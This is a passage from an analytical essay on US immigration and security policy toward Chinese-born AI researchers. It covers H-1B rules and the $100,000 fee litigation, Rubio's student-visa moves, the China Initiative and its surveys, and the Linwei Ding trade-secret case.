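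Hsu said America instead needs industrial policy, research investment and human capital produced at home, "or at least stealing it from abroad or however we get it". He did not propose an immigration policy to achieve this, and did not name a visa category, a number of admissions or a way of screening applicants.

Earlier in the conversation, Hsu said that "a big chunk" of the AI researchers Meta had just hired were educated in China, at least as undergraduates. People with that background usually enter the United States as graduate students, so they face the obstacles he complained of at the start of their path to the labs.

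He has said even less about suspicion. He jokingly asked Chan whether a New York Times essay on China's rise had made him "officially a CCP shill". Chan replied that people had called him that, while others objected to his describing China as a threat. In episode 118 of Manifold, *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou* (2026), Hsu spoke with Lou, who grew up in Shanghai and came to America to study at Yale. Lou thought that some of the more hawkish US venture firms avoided companies with majority Chinese ownership, even if the founders had moved to America. Hsu had asked about the law on investing in China, and he continued with that question.

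Hsu ran research at Michigan State from 2012 to 2020, a period that includes the first year and a half of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against Chinese economic espionage. He would have been well placed to see its effects on a large university, but his remarks to Chan and Lou are about national competition and don't show what he thought of the programme.

### From student visa to permanent residence

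A Chinese graduate who hopes to work in an American lab usually starts with a student visa. The applicant must persuade a consular officer that they intend to go home afterwards, which is difficult for anyone who hopes to stay. In 2020, a Trump proclamation added another obstacle by barring graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support the country's "military-civil fusion" strategy.

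After graduating, a student in a technical subject can work for up to three years on their student visa. The next step is normally the H-1B, which an employer must sponsor. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Companies compete for 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Universities are exempt from the cap.

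Because demand for visas exceeds supply, the government holds a lottery. If the chance of winning were 30% each year, a graduate with three attempts would lose all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). A rule from December 2025 gives better-paid jobs more entries in the draw, which should help frontier labs.

The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no cap or lottery. It suits a researcher with awards and widely cited papers. Someone who has spent years on pre-training at a lab that publishes little may find it harder to document their achievements, although a very high salary counts in their favour.

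Permanent residence is the last step, where birthplace matters more than citizenship. The law limits how many employment-based green cards can go to people from any one country each year, and it normally counts applicants by country of birth. A Canadian citizen born in Yunnan therefore joins the Chinese queue. Having a degree from Tsinghua does not put a Malaysian in that queue. People in the queue can usually keep extending an H-1B, but if they lose their job, they have about 60 days to find another sponsor or a different status. They may also need a new visa stamp after a trip abroad, so visiting their parents can lead to months of waiting for a security check.

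### The $100,000 H-1B fee

On 19 September 2025, Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. He said it would protect American workers from losing their jobs to lower-paid foreigners, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Trump’s US$100,000 H-1B visa fee* (2026). The law firm Adams and Reese describes it as a fee for "consular processing", meaning it applies to people who must collect their visa abroad. Government guidance exempted holders renewing their visas and most people switching from another visa inside the country. OpenAI could therefore hire a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford without paying the fee, but a university that hired a postdoc directly from Beijing would have to pay it.

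Courts have disagreed about whether the president can impose the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In December 2025 a federal court in Washington upheld the fee, reasoning that Congress had given the president broad authority to restrict entry (Jackson Lewis, *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court*). In a case brought by 20 states, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that the fee was an unlawful tax (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). The government kept collecting it until 24 July, when an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling, according to the National Law Review.

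Trump nevertheless extended the order by a year on 18 September, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). Anderson (2026) adds in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that the administration introduced further limits on hiring skilled foreigners at about the same time. By late September 2026, the order was still in place but the courts were blocking the fee, so employers who want to hire from abroad have to allow for the possibility that the fee may return.

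The burden would vary greatly between employers. The first two rows below use the unconfirmed pay range from the leaked list of Meta's staff. The other two salaries are illustrative.

| Employee | Annual pay | Fee as a share of one year's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Meta researcher, top of range | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Meta researcher, bottom of range | $10 million | 1% |
| Start-up engineer | $200,000 | 50% |
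| University postdoc | $65,000 | 154% |

Even spread over a three-year visa, the fee would add about half to the postdoc's salary, but it would be a trivial expense for Meta. The fee makes more sense as protection for Americans against cheap foreign labour when applied to postdocs than to frontier labs, where foreign staff are among the best-paid employees in the country. But the labs also hire people who trained at universities and start-ups, so the fee could affect them years later.

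### The moves against Chinese students

In spring 2025 the US government revoked the visas or legal status of many foreign students, often with little explanation. Angela Shen and a colleague at the newsletter ChinaTalk (2025) put the number at about 1,400 students and scholars in a month. They argued in the Washington Post that Trump risked handing China a "generation-defining victory" by cutting off the supply of talent.

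On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". He also said that future applicants from China and Hong Kong would face closer scrutiny. Rubio did not define the critical fields, but doctoral students in AI had good reason to expect that theirs was one.

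The policy then changed direction. In June Trump said that Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade deal, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the roughly 277,000 enrolled in 2023–24. Rubio's threatened mass revocation of visas did not happen that year, although the State Department began checking applicants' social media accounts. Neither Trump's announcements nor Rubio's changed the law, and consular officers still have wide discretion. A 22-year-old choosing between a doctorate at Tsinghua and one at Berkeley has to guess what US policy will be for the next five or six years.

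Chinese enrolment was falling well before any of this. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) puts the peak at 372,000 in 2019, and by 2023–24 enrolment had dropped by about a quarter, partly because of the pandemic. These totals cover every subject and level of study, so losing a few hundred outstanding AI students would barely change them. Simon concedes that limiting access may weaken China, but he regards openness as the American system's main advantage.

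### The China Initiative

Visa rules mostly affect attraction, but fear of investigation can also reduce retention, because it affects people who already have jobs and green cards.

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It also prosecuted academics, some of whom had joined the Thousand Talents Program, which China set up in 2008 to recruit expertise from overseas. Many of the academics were charged with hiding from American grant agencies that they had Chinese posts or funding, not with theft. The initiative reportedly led to 77 cases against 162 people, but the department never published a definition of a China Initiative case.

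Two prosecutions particularly damaged the China Initiative's reputation. Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of concealing Chinese affiliations when he applied for a federal grant. They dropped the case a year later, after learning that the grant agency had not required him to disclose them. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, faced similar charges over NASA funding. The jury could not reach a verdict, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021.

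The government had some reason to investigate. *Scientists as spies*, an article about the Thousand Talents cases, acknowledges "a clear problem with disclosure of foreign contracts and research integrity". In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his part in Thousand Talents. Grant agencies need to know who else is paying a researcher. But failing to disclose a contract is a different offence from espionage, and prosecuting both under the same programme name makes them easy to confuse. In an interview with The Wire China, the political scientist David Zweig criticised both China's efforts to get scientists to share American technology and the American response.

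The department ended the programme in February 2022. By then its effects had spread far beyond the defendants. Zweig estimated that there were about 15,000 academics from mainland China in the United States. The 162 defendants, not all of whom came from this group, equalled about 1% of that number. Yet in a 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, about half of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with about 12% of other scientists. The survey did not measure actual surveillance, and it included people born in America.

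A second survey connects this fear to career decisions. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that 61% of the scientists of Chinese descent surveyed had considered leaving the United States, and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. They also found that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began and that two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, the university's centre on China's economy.

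The survey answers are good evidence that the programme frightened people, but the 75% figure is weaker evidence that it drove them out. The pandemic began in the same period, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs. Most of the China-born scientists still intended to stay, which is consistent with the high retention among AI researchers. Frontier labs also pay for their own research, so if scientists avoided federal grants, it would affect the labs mainly through the universities that train their future staff.

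### The Linwei Ding case and secrets in people's heads

The case for suspicion is much stronger when it concerns an AI company's trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

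To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. The security argument does not depend on Chinese researchers being unusually disloyal. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on relatives who still live in China, so even an engineer who does not want to help may find it hard to refuse.

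Copying files also leaves traces, but a researcher can take a lot of knowledge out of a lab without copying anything. If much of a researcher's value is tacit knowledge or taste, as Shams and Hsu suggested, someone who knows which training experiments failed, and why, could save a rival months of work, and no court can make them forget what they know. A security official could reasonably conclude that it is safest to keep such knowledge from anyone who might go to China.

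But the same premise makes it harmful to drive away the researchers who already know them. Imagine 1,000 Chinese-born researchers in American labs, two of whom would steal secrets. Suppose a crackdown stops both thieves but makes 50 innocent colleagues leave, and 25 of these join Chinese companies. Whether the crackdown was worthwhile depends on what the two would have taken. If they could have copied the weights of a finished model (the numbers that training produces), which a rival could run almost at once, the theft might have been worse than all 25 departures. If they only had know-how, the crackdown would probably have helped China.

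The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government accused him of communist sympathies, took away his security clearance in 1950 and let him go to China five years later. He went on to lead China's missile programme. His case doesn't show how often this happens, but if a few people account for much of a lab's progress, as Hsu suspects, cases like his matter more than averages across all researchers.

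Hsu has made a similar argument about chips. In episode 118 he said he had told Biden administration officials that their sanctions were pushing China to build its own semiconductor industry. He thought they were trading a long-run advantage for a short-run lead, which would be worthwhile only if the United States reached human-level AI very soon. He did not extend this argument to researchers, and it doesn't fit them perfectly. Driving out a researcher hurts the United States sooner than a sanction does, because it gives China expertise instead of withholding something China lacks.

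Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Wu (2024), in *Tensions of the Endless Frontier*, points out that the Manhattan Project's biggest leak to the Soviet Union came from a British national. Labs can instead limit who can copy model weights, log unusual downloads and separate the most sensitive projects. These measures would work against thieves of any nationality. They would have been more useful against Ding than against a researcher who resigns and remembers what they learned, so they solve only part of the security problem.

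### American students

Another argument for restriction, unrelated to spying, is that universities and labs have less reason to improve American schools or make doctorates attractive to Americans if they can hire researchers already educated in other countries. Chan told Hsu that he had been to computer science talks at Princeton where the speaker and nearly everyone in the auditorium were Chinese. He took this as a sign of the depth of China's talent, but an American parent might ask why so few local students were there.

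Hsu's own diagnosis somewhat supports this argument. He told Chan that perhaps only a quarter of American computer science graduates know enough mathematics to read a research paper on large language models, whereas a Chinese graduate very likely does. He gave no data for the estimate. If it is roughly right, most American graduates lack the mathematics to compete for AI research jobs, and keeping foreigners out would not change that.

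Some evidence suggests that immigration can hurt native researchers. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians began arriving in large numbers in 1992, American mathematicians with overlapping specialties published less and were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities. But Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found that American patenting rose by about 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany, mostly because those fields attracted new American inventors.

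The difference may be that mathematics departments had a nearly fixed number of posts, so hiring one person meant turning away another. AI labs have been growing fast, and a good researcher can create work for others. Displacement is therefore a more serious worry for doctoral places and professorships than for jobs at OpenAI.

Better schools would also take a long time to help. A child who is 12 in 2026 would finish a doctorate in about 2041. Until then, the labs will have to hire people who already know the mathematics, many of whom are Chinese. The United States could admit them while teaching its own students better, and Hsu wants skilled people from both sources. The science cuts he complained of work against both, because federal grants also pay for many Americans' doctorates.
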